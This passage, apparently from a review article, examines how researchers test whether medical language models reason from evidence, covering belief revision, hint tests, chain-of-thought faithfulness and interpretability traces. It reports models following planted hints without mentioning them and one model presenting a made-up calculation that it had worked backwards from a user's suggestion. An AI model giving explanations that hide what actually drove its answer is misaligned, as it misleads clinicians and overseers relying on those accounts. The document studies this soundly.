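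Thinking had an inconsistent effect on the use of 0. Claude gave a non-zero rating 737 times with thinking on and 418 times with it off, while GPT-5.2's count fell slightly with thinking on, from 354 to 323. So training a model to reason does not inevitably make it underuse 0. The two Claude settings agreed with the physicians about equally well despite this large difference, which suggests that kappa penalizes disagreement too lightly to establish which setting handled weak evidence better.

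The answer key is also less reliable than that of an ordinary script concordance test. Two physicians rated each step, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Fournier and colleagues warn against panels of fewer than ten.

When the researchers added a physician's explanation of each finding, GPT-5.2's kappa rose from 0.68 to 0.80. But the explanations reveal too much of the answer to support Mehandru and colleagues' suggestion that the rise may point to a weakness in how models revise their beliefs rather than in what they know. One explanation calls a fast heartbeat "a nonspecific sign", which makes a rating near 0 the obvious choice.

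In one of their printed cases, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right diagnosis after misjudging some of the evidence. A correct diagnosis therefore does not show that a model judged all the evidence correctly.

### Asking for a number

Researchers can avoid the panel and the scale by asking for a probability before and after a test result. If studies have measured the test's likelihood ratio, they can calculate the correct revision.

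Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, had GPT-4, a model now several generations old, estimate the probability of a diagnosis before and after a test result. They ran five cases 100 times each and compared the estimates with those of 553 clinicians from an earlier survey. After a negative result, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians in all five cases. After a positive result, it did better in two cases, about the same in two and worse in one.

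But the error in a final probability combines the error in the initial probability with the error in the revision. Dividing the odds after the result by the odds before it isolates the revision. The table shows this ratio for the median answers in the three cases where the reference figures allow it. The correct ratios come from the same calculation on the reference ranges, done once with the low ends and once with the high ends.

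| Disease and test result | Correct ratio | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, positive | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Pneumonia, negative | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer, positive | 15–33 | 8.6 | 19 |
| Breast cancer, negative | under 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, positive | 2–3 | 72 | 21 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, negative | 0.4–0.7 | 1.7 | 0.47 |

On this measure the typical clinician beat GPT-4 in five rows out of six, almost the reverse of the published comparison. (These are ratios of medians, so they describe typical answers and not any one doctor. GPT-4's median starting probability for breast cancer, 1%, also lies outside its own printed range of 2–2%. Using 2% would not change which of the two was closer.)

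The negative pneumonia test shows that a final estimate can be fairly accurate even when the revision is the wrong size. GPT-4 ended at 25%, fairly near the reference range of 10–19%, while the clinicians ended at 50%. However, GPT-4 had started too high, at 72% instead of 25–42%, and this error was partly cancelled out when it cut the odds by far too much.

GPT-4's median probability for cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) rose from 3% to 5% after a *negative* test. A negative result on a useful test has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it can only lower the probability. The two numbers look more like separate guesses, each plausible by itself, than like an estimate and its revision.

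GPT-4 did far better on a purely hypothetical test with the statistics supplied. It correctly put the chance of disease after a positive result at 2%, while the typical clinician said 95%. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test never misses it but gives 5% of healthy people a false alarm. About 50 healthy people then test positive for every sick one, so the chance of disease after a positive result is about 2%. Weisenthal (2023), in *ChatGPT and post-test probability*, similarly found that ChatGPT made more mistakes with Bayes' rule when the variables had medical names. These early models could evidently do the arithmetic but did not reliably apply it to a described patient.

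The clinicians' 95% is also a reason to doubt expert panels, though people's estimates depend heavily on how the test information is presented. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites a study in which 8% of doctors' estimates were successful when they were given a test's sensitivity and specificity, 34% when they were given likelihood ratios, and 73% when they were given a graph.

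Even a published likelihood ratio is an estimate. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) shows that if a test's accuracy is uncertain enough, the range of possible post-test probabilities can extend both above and below the pre-test probability, whichever result comes back. A model that barely changes its probability estimate in such a case may be right. But this uncertainty can't justify a ratio of 72 where the reference figures imply 2 or 3.

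### Graded revisions that may still be wrong

In October 2026, Zeng and Zhang tested numerical revision on a much larger scale in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, though their controlled experiments used a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model estimated the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers then worsened or improved the patient's breathing measurements by the same small, moderate or large steps, and left the model's previous estimate in the prompt.

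| Strength of the edit | Worse measurements | Better measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

Neutral additions produced no change. So this model varied the size of its revisions and ignored what was irrelevant, which McCoy's much larger models had failed to do. Its task was easier, because it could repeat its previous number and was not asked how a particular irrelevant finding affected a particular hypothesis.

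The model's estimates were nevertheless almost useless as forecasts. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who wouldn't, it ranked them correctly only about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can adjust its estimates smoothly as a finding gets stronger and still give that finding the wrong weight.

Zeng and Zhang treat the larger response to bad news as a fault. It may be, but equal changes in a measurement are not necessarily equally strong evidence. A fall in blood oxygen from 97% to 88% is alarming, while a rise of the same size from 97% is impossible because saturation can't exceed 100%. Without a known likelihood ratio for each edit, we can't tell from the experiment what the correct revision was.

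The same gap affects another of their results. They replaced the model's previous estimate with an invented one. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points, although the current measurements were identical. A model with access to all the relevant data should have ignored the invented number. But if an earlier estimate summarises evidence that is no longer visible, it should count under Bayes' rule, and if the new data are uninformative, the full 80-point difference should carry over. How much of the 26 points is error depends on how much reason the model had to trust the invented number.

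The published evidence on the models of late 2026 mostly concerns confidence in a final answer. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), every answer to which GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 90% was correct. It gave probabilities that high on nearly all the exam questions and on 44% of 52 diagnostic cases. This is a good result, but about 23 cases without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. The study also doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol would have changed its probability by the right amount if a patient's test result had been different, because it gave each probability after seeing all the evidence.

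## Explanations that did not produce the diagnosis

So far, researchers have had to use changes in a model's answers to infer how it reached a diagnosis. Reading the model's own explanation would be much easier, but that only works if the explanation describes what produced the diagnosis.

### Accurate, plausible or faithful

An answer is accurate if it is correct. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the answer. A faithful explanation can be implausible. For example, "This wording matches a case on a web page, and the answer there was appendicitis" would not convince a doctor, but it could be exactly how the model reached its answer.

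Readers can judge whether a model's explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate chatbot answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy and Claude 4.1 Opus 3.65, while the laypeople trusted the two almost equally (3.98 and 3.91). The study treats some of the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but physicians reading an answer can only check its logic and medical content.

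A post-hoc explanation is one that didn't help produce the answer. The term describes only the explanation, so it can apply however the model reached its diagnosis, as the table shows for the young woman with abdominal pain.

| What produced "appendicitis" | What a faithful explanation would report |
|---|---|
| Recall of the published case | The text matches a case with that answer |
| Matching a case template | The patient is young and feverish, with pain that moved to the lower right |
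| Anchoring on the first hypothesis | Appendicitis looked likely early on, and later findings got too little weight |
| Weighing the findings | The pain and fever favour appendicitis, and the pregnancy test all but rules out its closest rival |

A model could write the explanation in the last row in any of the four situations. The explanation would be true only in the last, and even there it could be post-hoc, because the model might have weighed the findings before writing it. Evidence that an explanation is post-hoc therefore means that the explanation can't be used as proof that the model weighed the patient's findings, but it doesn't show that the model ignored them.

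An explanation given after a diagnosis can still be faithful. A doctor who recognises appendicitis at a glance may afterwards correctly name the finding that led to the diagnosis. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning text "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set stricter criteria. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the steps must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They call these criteria jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly. Not requiring soundness is better here, because a doctor would want an accurate account of the model's reasoning even when that reasoning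 is bad.

### Hiding the evidence that a step cites

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether models' explanations match what drives their answers. They gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025 and since superseded. Each model had to write up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, and then choose an answer. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with the word "redacted" and asked again.

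The edit changes the question, and the model then answers the new version from scratch, though the study describes this as removing a reasoning step. The test can therefore show whether the model's answer depended on the finding that a step cited, but not whether writing the step helped.

| Model | Accuracy on the full question | Accuracy with one quotation hidden | Hidden quotations that changed the answer |
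|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% |

(The paper's text puts Claude's fall at 1 point, but the error rates it reports imply about 8, as in the table.)

Hiding evidence harmed more answers than it helped in all three models, which is why their accuracy fell. Afolabi and colleagues mistakenly claim the opposite, and they rely partly on that claim to conclude that the steps often didn't cause the answers. Hiding a quotation corrected 31% of ChatGPT-5's wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones, but the model had 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. On average, it gained about 2.5 right answers (8 × 0.31) and lost about 4.6 (92 × 0.05).

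The 10–12% is still low, and some of it may be random variation, since the study doesn't report how often answers changed when the question stayed the same. Other details in a case often support the same answer, so a low figure is less damaging to the explanations than it would be if each cited finding were the only support. In the paper's own example, a six-month-old boy with repeated infections, silver hair, and white blood cells full of microbes has Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. One edit hid the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so a model that relied heavily on them would have lost almost no information.

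A finding that appears only once can also matter without being necessary. Suppose the odds of a disease against its rival start at 1 to 4 and three independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they raise the odds to 250 to 1. Hiding any one of them lowers the odds to 25 to 1, but the probability falls only from 99.6% to 96.2%. The diagnosis stays the same whichever finding is hidden, so this test would count all three steps as having no effect, although each finding multiplied the odds by ten. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without each finding would reveal its effect.

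*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct clinical answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. Redundancy may also explain this result. If the score depends on answers changing after an edit, easy questions will tend to score badly, because they usually contain several findings that support the same answer and a model can still answer correctly when one is removed.

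### Telling the model the answer

In another experiment on the same 100 questions, Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular option was correct. They checked whether the model chose that option and whether its explanation mentioned the hint. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
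|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 85% | 0% |

With correct hints, all three models scored 99–100% and none mentioned the hint. Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them, though a mention would at least have alerted the reader to the hint.

The rates of mention are probably somewhat too low, because the models had only two to four sentences for their reasoning and a program searched for set phrases such as "the hint suggests". The program would have missed "since the stated answer is B", although the researchers' spot checks agreed with its results. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons by default in text that users don't see, so its visible explanation may be a summary that left out the hint.

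Following a hint can be good reasoning, because a hint is evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 90% and each of the other four options 2.5%, so the odds of B against A are 1 to 36. The prompt then includes a hint that B is correct. Suppose such hints are right 99% of the time, and the wrong ones name one of the four incorrect options at random. The hint would name B with probability 0.99 if B were correct and 0.0025 if A were, a likelihood ratio of 396. The new odds are 396/36, or 11 to 1 in favour of B.

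A model that treated the prompt as this reliable would be right to switch. Doing so would be dangerous with a real patient, whose referral letter may contain someone else's wrong diagnosis. But the error would be overestimating the letter's reliability, and the experiment can't show how well the model weighs symptoms. A separate problem is that if the explanation gives only clinical reasons, the doctor can't know that the diagnosis came from the letter.

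Hidden cues don't always change a model's answer. In a third experiment, the models saw three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, followed by a question whose correct option was not B. They chose B only 1–2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but it had little effect on the answers. By contrast, an older study that Barez and colleagues cite found that reordering the options cut accuracy by up to 36% in models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0.

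Gemini scored 97% when the correct option was not B, but only 80% when it was B, as in the three examples. Perhaps Gemini avoided a fourth B in a row. The study counted only switches towards B, so it would have missed switches away from B.

### Does a chain have to mention the hint?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a chain of thought leaves out a hint. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain alone isn't enough to explain an answer. They cite tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They think chains are incomplete partly because a model computes many things in parallel, while a chain is a single line of words. For example, a model may both calculate a square root and recall it, but its chain will probably describe only one.

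They also worry about how people use these chains. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, with extra checks for medicine and other high-stakes fields. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 based their method or safety argument on the assumption that the chain was a true account of the model's reasoning.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of that paper. They argue that a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any explanation in words omits something. They gave non-medical questions with planted hints to models, mostly open ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then ran other tests on the chains that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

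One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and about 60% in one setting with Llama-3.2-3B. Those chains had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

Another test generated many chains for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint came from a "Stanford professor", gemma-3-4b mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the single chains were merely incomplete. But a model that randomly mentions the hint in 13% of chains would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). They reply that chance can't explain why the rate kept rising with more attempts, but any fixed chance above zero produces such a rise. The single-chain rate is also more relevant in practice,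 because a doctor normally reads only one chain.

Their strongest evidence comes from swapping chains between prompts. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Then

indirect effect = *p*(question without the hint, chain written with it) − *p*(question without the hint, chain written without it).

Both terms use the same question, without a hint, so any difference must come from the chain. With the professor's hint, the effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, although the chains never mentioned the professor. Similar runs with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B gave the same result in several settings.

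This could happen in medicine. If a hint suggested that the young woman had a kidney stone, the chain might cover her one-sided pain in detail and her fever only briefly. The hint would then affect the diagnosis through the chain without being mentioned in it.

However, some of the chains state an answer, and a chain that ends with "so the answer is B" would raise the probability of B even if the reasoning before it had no effect. Unless the researchers removed such statements, the indirect effect partly measures copying. Their automatic check for mentions of the hint was also poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall. But when they used only chains containing none of the hint's words, they got the same results from the three-dots test and from a test that made the model unlearn individual steps.

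The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava show that text that omits a hint can still help produce the answer, so the omission doesn't prove that the text is post-hoc. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include every critical cause, so a chain of thought that omits a decisive hint fails. They now acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

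Barez and colleagues have the better argument when a doctor is deciding whether to accept a diagnosis, because the hint is what the doctor most needs to know about. Zaman and Srivastava's caution matters more to a researcher working out how the model reached the diagnosis. For instance, GPT-5's reasoning in the *MedEinst* experiment often left out the swapped finding, but that finding could still have affected the answer.

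Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. Their example is a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification helps the doctor check the diagnosis against the patient, but the doctor can't tell from it that the model may fail on a patient who only looks similar to those cases.

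### Stopping the chain partway

In a truncation test, researchers cut off a model's chain of thought partway and have the model answer from what it has written so far. If it gives the same answer after a quarter of the chain as it does after the whole chain, the other three quarters probably didn't determine that answer. The test is less informative about the first quarter, which may have determined the answer or may have been unnecessary too.

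Xu and colleagues edited the reasoning chains of 14 models, most of them small or old, on four sets of medical questions. In some runs they kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and let the model continue. In others they deleted, altered or reordered steps. The median effect of the edits on accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models it was within 1.6 points of zero. GPT-4o stayed at 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 82%. Nine open models also did about as well when they answered without a reasoning chain.

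Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible chain of reasoning is largely decorative. That is probably right for these questions, but the models still had the question and could redo the missing steps. Many of the questions may also need no chain. One asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, which is a matter of recall. Barez and colleagues report the argument that chains are necessary for harder problems, and they suggest measuring faithfulness separately for each kind of task.

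The headline figure from Xu and colleagues needs more caution. They edited details in the questions, for example changing "acute" to "chronic" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases, the new chain of thought didn't mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same. But two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model that read the new detail and rightly gave it no importance could produce the same result.

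### Diagnoses already stated in unfinished reasoning

Researchers can also read a chain without intervening, to see when a diagnosis first appears. Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) did this in *MamaReason* with a version of Google's Gemma 4 31B that they had trained on maternal and child health. They tested it on 217 pairs of patient descriptions. The two patients in each pair were similar, but some of their details supported different diagnoses.

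In 94 cases, the model produced no usable answer on its first attempt, usually because it reached the limit of 3,000 tokens while still reasoning. In 75 of these, a program found an explicit choice in the unfinished text, such as "Let's stick with vasa previa" (a dangerous position of the fetal blood vessels). When the researchers made the model finish, its diagnosis matched that choice in 67 of the 75.

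This could happen if the model had already decided on a diagnosis and its written reasoning had no effect. But the program picked out the last diagnosis the model had chosen, and the reasoning before that point may have produced it. The final answer would match the conclusion of the reasoning in either case.

Adewuyi and colleagues learned more by also reading the diagnosis earlier, as soon as the model had chosen the same one twice, typically after about 1,270 tokens. The diagnosis at that point was correct for both patients in 122 pairs, compared with 129 for the model's last choice. Most of the later text therefore left the diagnosis unchanged, but some of it improved it.

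The model got 138 pairs right under the full procedure, in which it reasoned and then had to finish, and 116 with its reasoning switched off. Unlike the chains that Xu and colleagues studied, this reasoning seems to have helped, although the two conditions also had different length limits. But the gain doesn't prove that the content of the reasoning helped. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens improved performance on some tasks, apparently because they let the model do more computation.

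### Similar patients, different explanations

If a model's explanations reflected a stable way of diagnosing, it should explain its diagnoses of similar patients in similar ways. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, June 2026) tested this on 750 explanations, generated by giving 50 published NEJM cases to five models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) under three prompts.

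GPT-5.4 turned each explanation into a graph, with points for findings and diagnoses and arrows for relations such as "supports" or "argues against". Patel then scored the similarity of pairs of graphs from 0 to 1. Pairs from the same clinical group averaged 0.475, and pairs from different groups averaged 0.472. Patel concludes that the models are competent but not consistent.

The score could hardly have shown anything else, because the graph's clinical content barely affects it. In Patel's own breakdown, about 89% of the average score comes from the graph's form, another 11% or so from treating two graphs as identical when both lack a certain kind of descriptive term, and only about 0.3% from the findings and diagnoses. The label matching was also very strict, so "fever" and "temperature of 38.1 °C" would presumably count as unrelated. Randomly shuffling the labels still gave a score of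 0.466.

Patel also compared the content alone. Similar cases overlapped slightly more than dissimilar ones (0.0021 against 0.0006), but both are close to zero, and the content of two graphs made from the *same* explanation matched at only 0.43. A looser method that allowed for synonyms didn't change the result much. The study also has no comparison with doctors, so it can't show that doctors' explanations would be more consistent. Cases reach the journal partly because they are unusual, so two patients with kidney disease may well need quite different arguments.

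Even a reliable finding of inconsistency would be hard to interpret, because a model that weighed each patient's findings might give less consistent explanations than one that used the same template for every kidney patient. Patel found something similar when the prompt told the models to test each diagnosis against its rivals. Their explanations contained about a third more of this comparison but became no more alike.

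### A diagnosis that the model had not yet written

All these experiments compare text with text. Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can look for the diagnosis there. Anthropic published an example in 2025 using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have since replaced.

The prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom worth asking about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both of which point to preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder with high blood pressure. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia".

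To trace the answer, the researchers used a second network that approximates the model's computations with units called features. Each feature tends to be active when a recognisable concept is involved, and the researchers could estimate how strongly one feature drives another. In this case:

1. Features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the other findings were active.
2. They activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure.
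3. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, the main alternative, were active at the same time.
4. The preeclampsia features activated features for its other symptoms, including the two most likely answers.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became less active, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The model had therefore represented the diagnosis before writing it, and that representation helped produce the answer.

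After giving its answer, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. This explanation was post-hoc in the sense that it came after the answer, but it named the diagnosis that had driven the choice, which no test of the text alone could have established.

The trace doesn't show that the model weighed the findings correctly, because a case template for preeclampsia would also connect pregnancy and high blood pressure to the diagnosis. In another of the researchers' cases, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model proposed a question about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. Its explanation sounded like a comparison of the possible causes. But the trace showed only weak links from the man's symptoms to the features for a blocked artery, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared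 how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

One traced case shows that a model *can* form a diagnosis internally and use it, but not how often this happens, especially in harder cases or current models. The preeclampsia case had textbook symptoms, the trace captured only part of the computation, and the researchers published examples where the method had worked. They describe the case as a proof of concept and warn against relying on such tools without medical experts.

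The same study did find an explanation that misrepresented how the model got its answer, though in arithmetic. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, but it couldn't calculate the cosine. The user suggested that the result was 4. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine, as if it had calculated it, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from 4. A hint test could have shown that the suggestion changed the answer, but the trace also showed how the model had made up a step to fit it.

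## Combining the tests to separate the explanations

Anthropic's researchers could trace an answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku because they had access to its internal computations. Outsiders testing a commercial model can only vary its input and record its answers, and the result of any one variation fits several explanations. For instance, comparing cases from before and after a training cutoff tests only for recall.

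The table sets out what each route predicts, assuming that the model diagnosed the original case correctly and knows the diseases involved.

| Route | Similar case, never published | Deciding finding changed | Irrelevant edit | Findings reordered | Could its explanation cite the deciding finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case recall | Often wrong | Old diagnosis, if the case is still recognisable | Same, unless the edit removes the identifying detail | Usually the same | Yes |
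| Template matching | Right if the patient is typical | Old diagnosis | Same | Same | Yes |
| Anchoring | Right if the first impression is right | Old diagnosis, unless the change comes early | Same | May change | Yes |
| Evidence reasoning | Right | New diagnosis | Same | Same | Yes |

Changing the finding that decides the diagnosis separates evidence reasoning from the other explanations, but a model that keeps its old diagnosis could be recalling the case, matching a template or anchoring on early findings. Using a new case makes recall unlikely, and reordering the findings can expose anchoring. Editing an irrelevant detail, which should not change the diagnosis, serves as the control.

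The last column is the same in every row, so reading the explanation can't show how the model reached its diagnosis. Tests that remove or cut short the written reasoning check whether that text helped produce the answer. This is a different question, so their results need to be reported separately.

A model may also recall one case and weigh the evidence in the next, so results from many cases estimate how often its diagnoses fit the pattern in each row of the table.

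### What a new case leaves open

A model can sometimes diagnose a new case from very little evidence. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the opening words of 50 NEJM case conferences published after its training cutoff. A full case presentation has about 1,600 tokens. From the first 50 or fewer, roughly 40 words, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis among ten possibilities in 42% of cases. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the model matches a few details, such as age and main symptom, to a typical presentation.

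The 42% counts a correct diagnosis anywhere among ten guesses, so it overstates how much the openings reveal. GPT-5 put the correct diagnosis first in only 12% of cases, or six of the 50. For those six, the original version can't show whether GPT-5 uses the later findings, because it ranked the correct diagnosis first without them. An edited version could, because its opening would point to the wrong disease.

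### A study built from the parts

Most of what a better study needs already exists in separate experiments. One design would combine the parts as follows:

1. Physicians write 200 new cases and keep them unpublished until testing ends.
2. They prepare four versions of each case: the original, one with a changed deciding finding, one with an irrelevant edit of similar length in the same place, and one that moves the changed deciding finding to the opening.
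3. The model reads the whole case and names its leading diagnosis in free text.
4. In separate conversations, the researchers check that the model can diagnose both diseases from textbook descriptions and knows what the deciding finding means.
5. Other physicians answer the same versions, and none of them sees two versions of one case.
6. The model answers every version several times, each time in a new conversation.

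Physicians should write the edits because models often write them badly. In Deb Purkayastha and colleagues' experiment, only a quarter of the model-written edits worked, and 26% of the failures changed more of the case than necessary.

The edit also has to replace the deciding finding, not just delete it. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, point out that deleting "no chest pain" removes information about chest pain but doesn't indicate that the patient has it.

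Their audit of five small open models also shows that single edits can miss problems. They looked for combinations of findings that shifted a model's preference by more than the separate findings did. Medical reviewers judged 11 of the 130 combinations they examined to be invalid or shortcut-like, including some in which "no recent travel" raised support for asthma. Testing one finding at a time detected none of the 11, and testing pairs detected four. (The search that produced the 11 used combinations of up to three findings, so it found all of them by construction.) The new study should therefore change two findings together in some cases.

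Recording the model's probabilities, where the developer makes them available, would reveal effects that don't change the leading diagnosis. When Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis from one case, a Qwen model's preference for that disease fell sharply, but it remained the leading diagnosis.

The physicians' answers show whether the edited cases are harder for everyone. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians and models on triage decisions, such as whether a patient needs to be seen in person. The researchers changed the patient's gender or tone of writing, then collected 7,356 answers from ten physicians and ran five models three times on each version. All five models are now old. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict in 91.7% of the original cases, but its accuracy dropped by 10 points when the patient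 wrote in a more colourful tone.

The study reports that no physician saw two versions of a case. That can't be true of all four datasets, because two of them have about 15 physician answers per case and there were only ten physicians. Anyone who remembered an earlier version might have repeated their verdict, which would make the physicians seem more consistent than they are. Getting three independent answers to each of four versions would take at least 12 physicians.

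### A worked result

Suppose a model answers the original and edited versions of all 200 cases, and the researchers take its most common diagnosis across the repeated runs as its answer. The table shows invented results for the two main edits.

| Outcome | Deciding finding changed | Irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 110 | 126 |
| Right only in the original | 30 | 14 |
| Right only in the edited version | 12 | 12 |
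| Wrong in both versions | 48 | 48 |
| Accuracy, original → edited | 70% → 61% | 70% → 69% |

Changing the deciding finding lowers accuracy by 9 points. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a fall. It uses only the pairs with different outcomes in the two versions, called discordant pairs, because the other 158 contribute equally to both scores. If the model were equally good at both versions, each of the 42 discordant pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, so about 21 would fall on each side. With *b* pairs right only in the original and *c* right only in the edited version,

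χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / 42 ≈ 7.7.

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). Pairing the versions matters because treating them as 400 unrelated patients would give p ≈ 0.06 for the same fall.

An exact version of the test, which treats each discordant pair as a coin toss, gives p ≈ 0.008. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and preferred either the formula above or a "mid-p" correction, which also gives about 0.005 here. The choice matters more when there are few discordant pairs. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* warns that a significant result can then depend on just a few cases.

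Repeated runs don't add pairs. If the researchers ran each version five times and counted the results as 1,000 pairs, the same proportions would give a chi-square of 38.6, but the study would still contain only 200 cases. The repeats are useful for measuring random variation, or how often the outcome changes when the text stays the same.

### Comparing the two falls

For the irrelevant edit, the discordant pairs split 14 to 12, so χ² = 2²/26 ≈ 0.15 (p ≈ 0.7). Accuracy falls by 1 point, compared with 9 for the deciding edit. The general disturbance of editing a case doesn't explain this 8-point difference, which suggests that the model has particular trouble when an edit changes the correct diagnosis.

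One significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two falls differ. The researchers have to test the difference directly, which is simple because the original version cancels out:

(original − deciding edit) − (original − irrelevant edit) = irrelevant edit − deciding edit.

They can therefore apply McNemar's test to the two edited versions, where the model is right in 138 and 122 cases. The result depends on how many cases have different outcomes in the two versions, which the table doesn't show. If the edits affected cases independently of each other, about 57 cases would differ, giving χ² = 16²/57 ≈ 4.5 and p ≈ 0.03, a much weaker result than the first. A study would need about 350 cases, not 200, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

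Accuracy can also stay level when a model ignores the deciding finding completely. A model might give both versions of every case the same diagnosis, choosing the original disease in 100 pairs and the rival in the other 100. It would be right only in the original version for the first 100 pairs and only in the edited version for the rest. The chi-square would be 0, even though the model never changed its diagnosis. Counting the pairs it diagnosed correctly in both versions would reveal the problem, because that count would also be 0.

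If the model kept the old diagnosis in 20 of the 30 pairs it got right only in the original, it probably overlooked or underweighted the changed finding in those 20. Moving that finding to the opening of the case would help separate the remaining explanations. If the model then got five of the 20 right, anchoring would plausibly explain those five, provided that rerunning the case without moving the finding didn't correct as many. Template matching would be more plausible for the other 15.

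### Real counts from 217 pairs

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of real counts that allows the same calculation. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases, each with an original and an edited version, and models answered in free text. GPT-4o, using a system that retrieved medical references, got both versions right in 107 pairs, only the original in 60, only the edited version in 32 and neither in 18. Its accuracy fell from 77% on the originals to 64% on the edited versions, and McNemar's test gives χ² = 28²/92 ≈ 8.5 (p ≈ 0.004).

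Adewuyi and colleagues emphasise a different gap, between the model's 77% accuracy on the originals and the 49% of pairs in which it got both versions right. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because getting two cases right is harder than getting one right. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, the model would get both right in 0.77 × 0.64, or about 49%, of pairs, which almost exactly matches the result. The 13-point fall in accuracy, from 77% on the originals to 64% on the edited versions, is better evidence that the edits caused errors, but the study included no irrelevant edits for comparison, and the edited diagnoses may simply have been harder.

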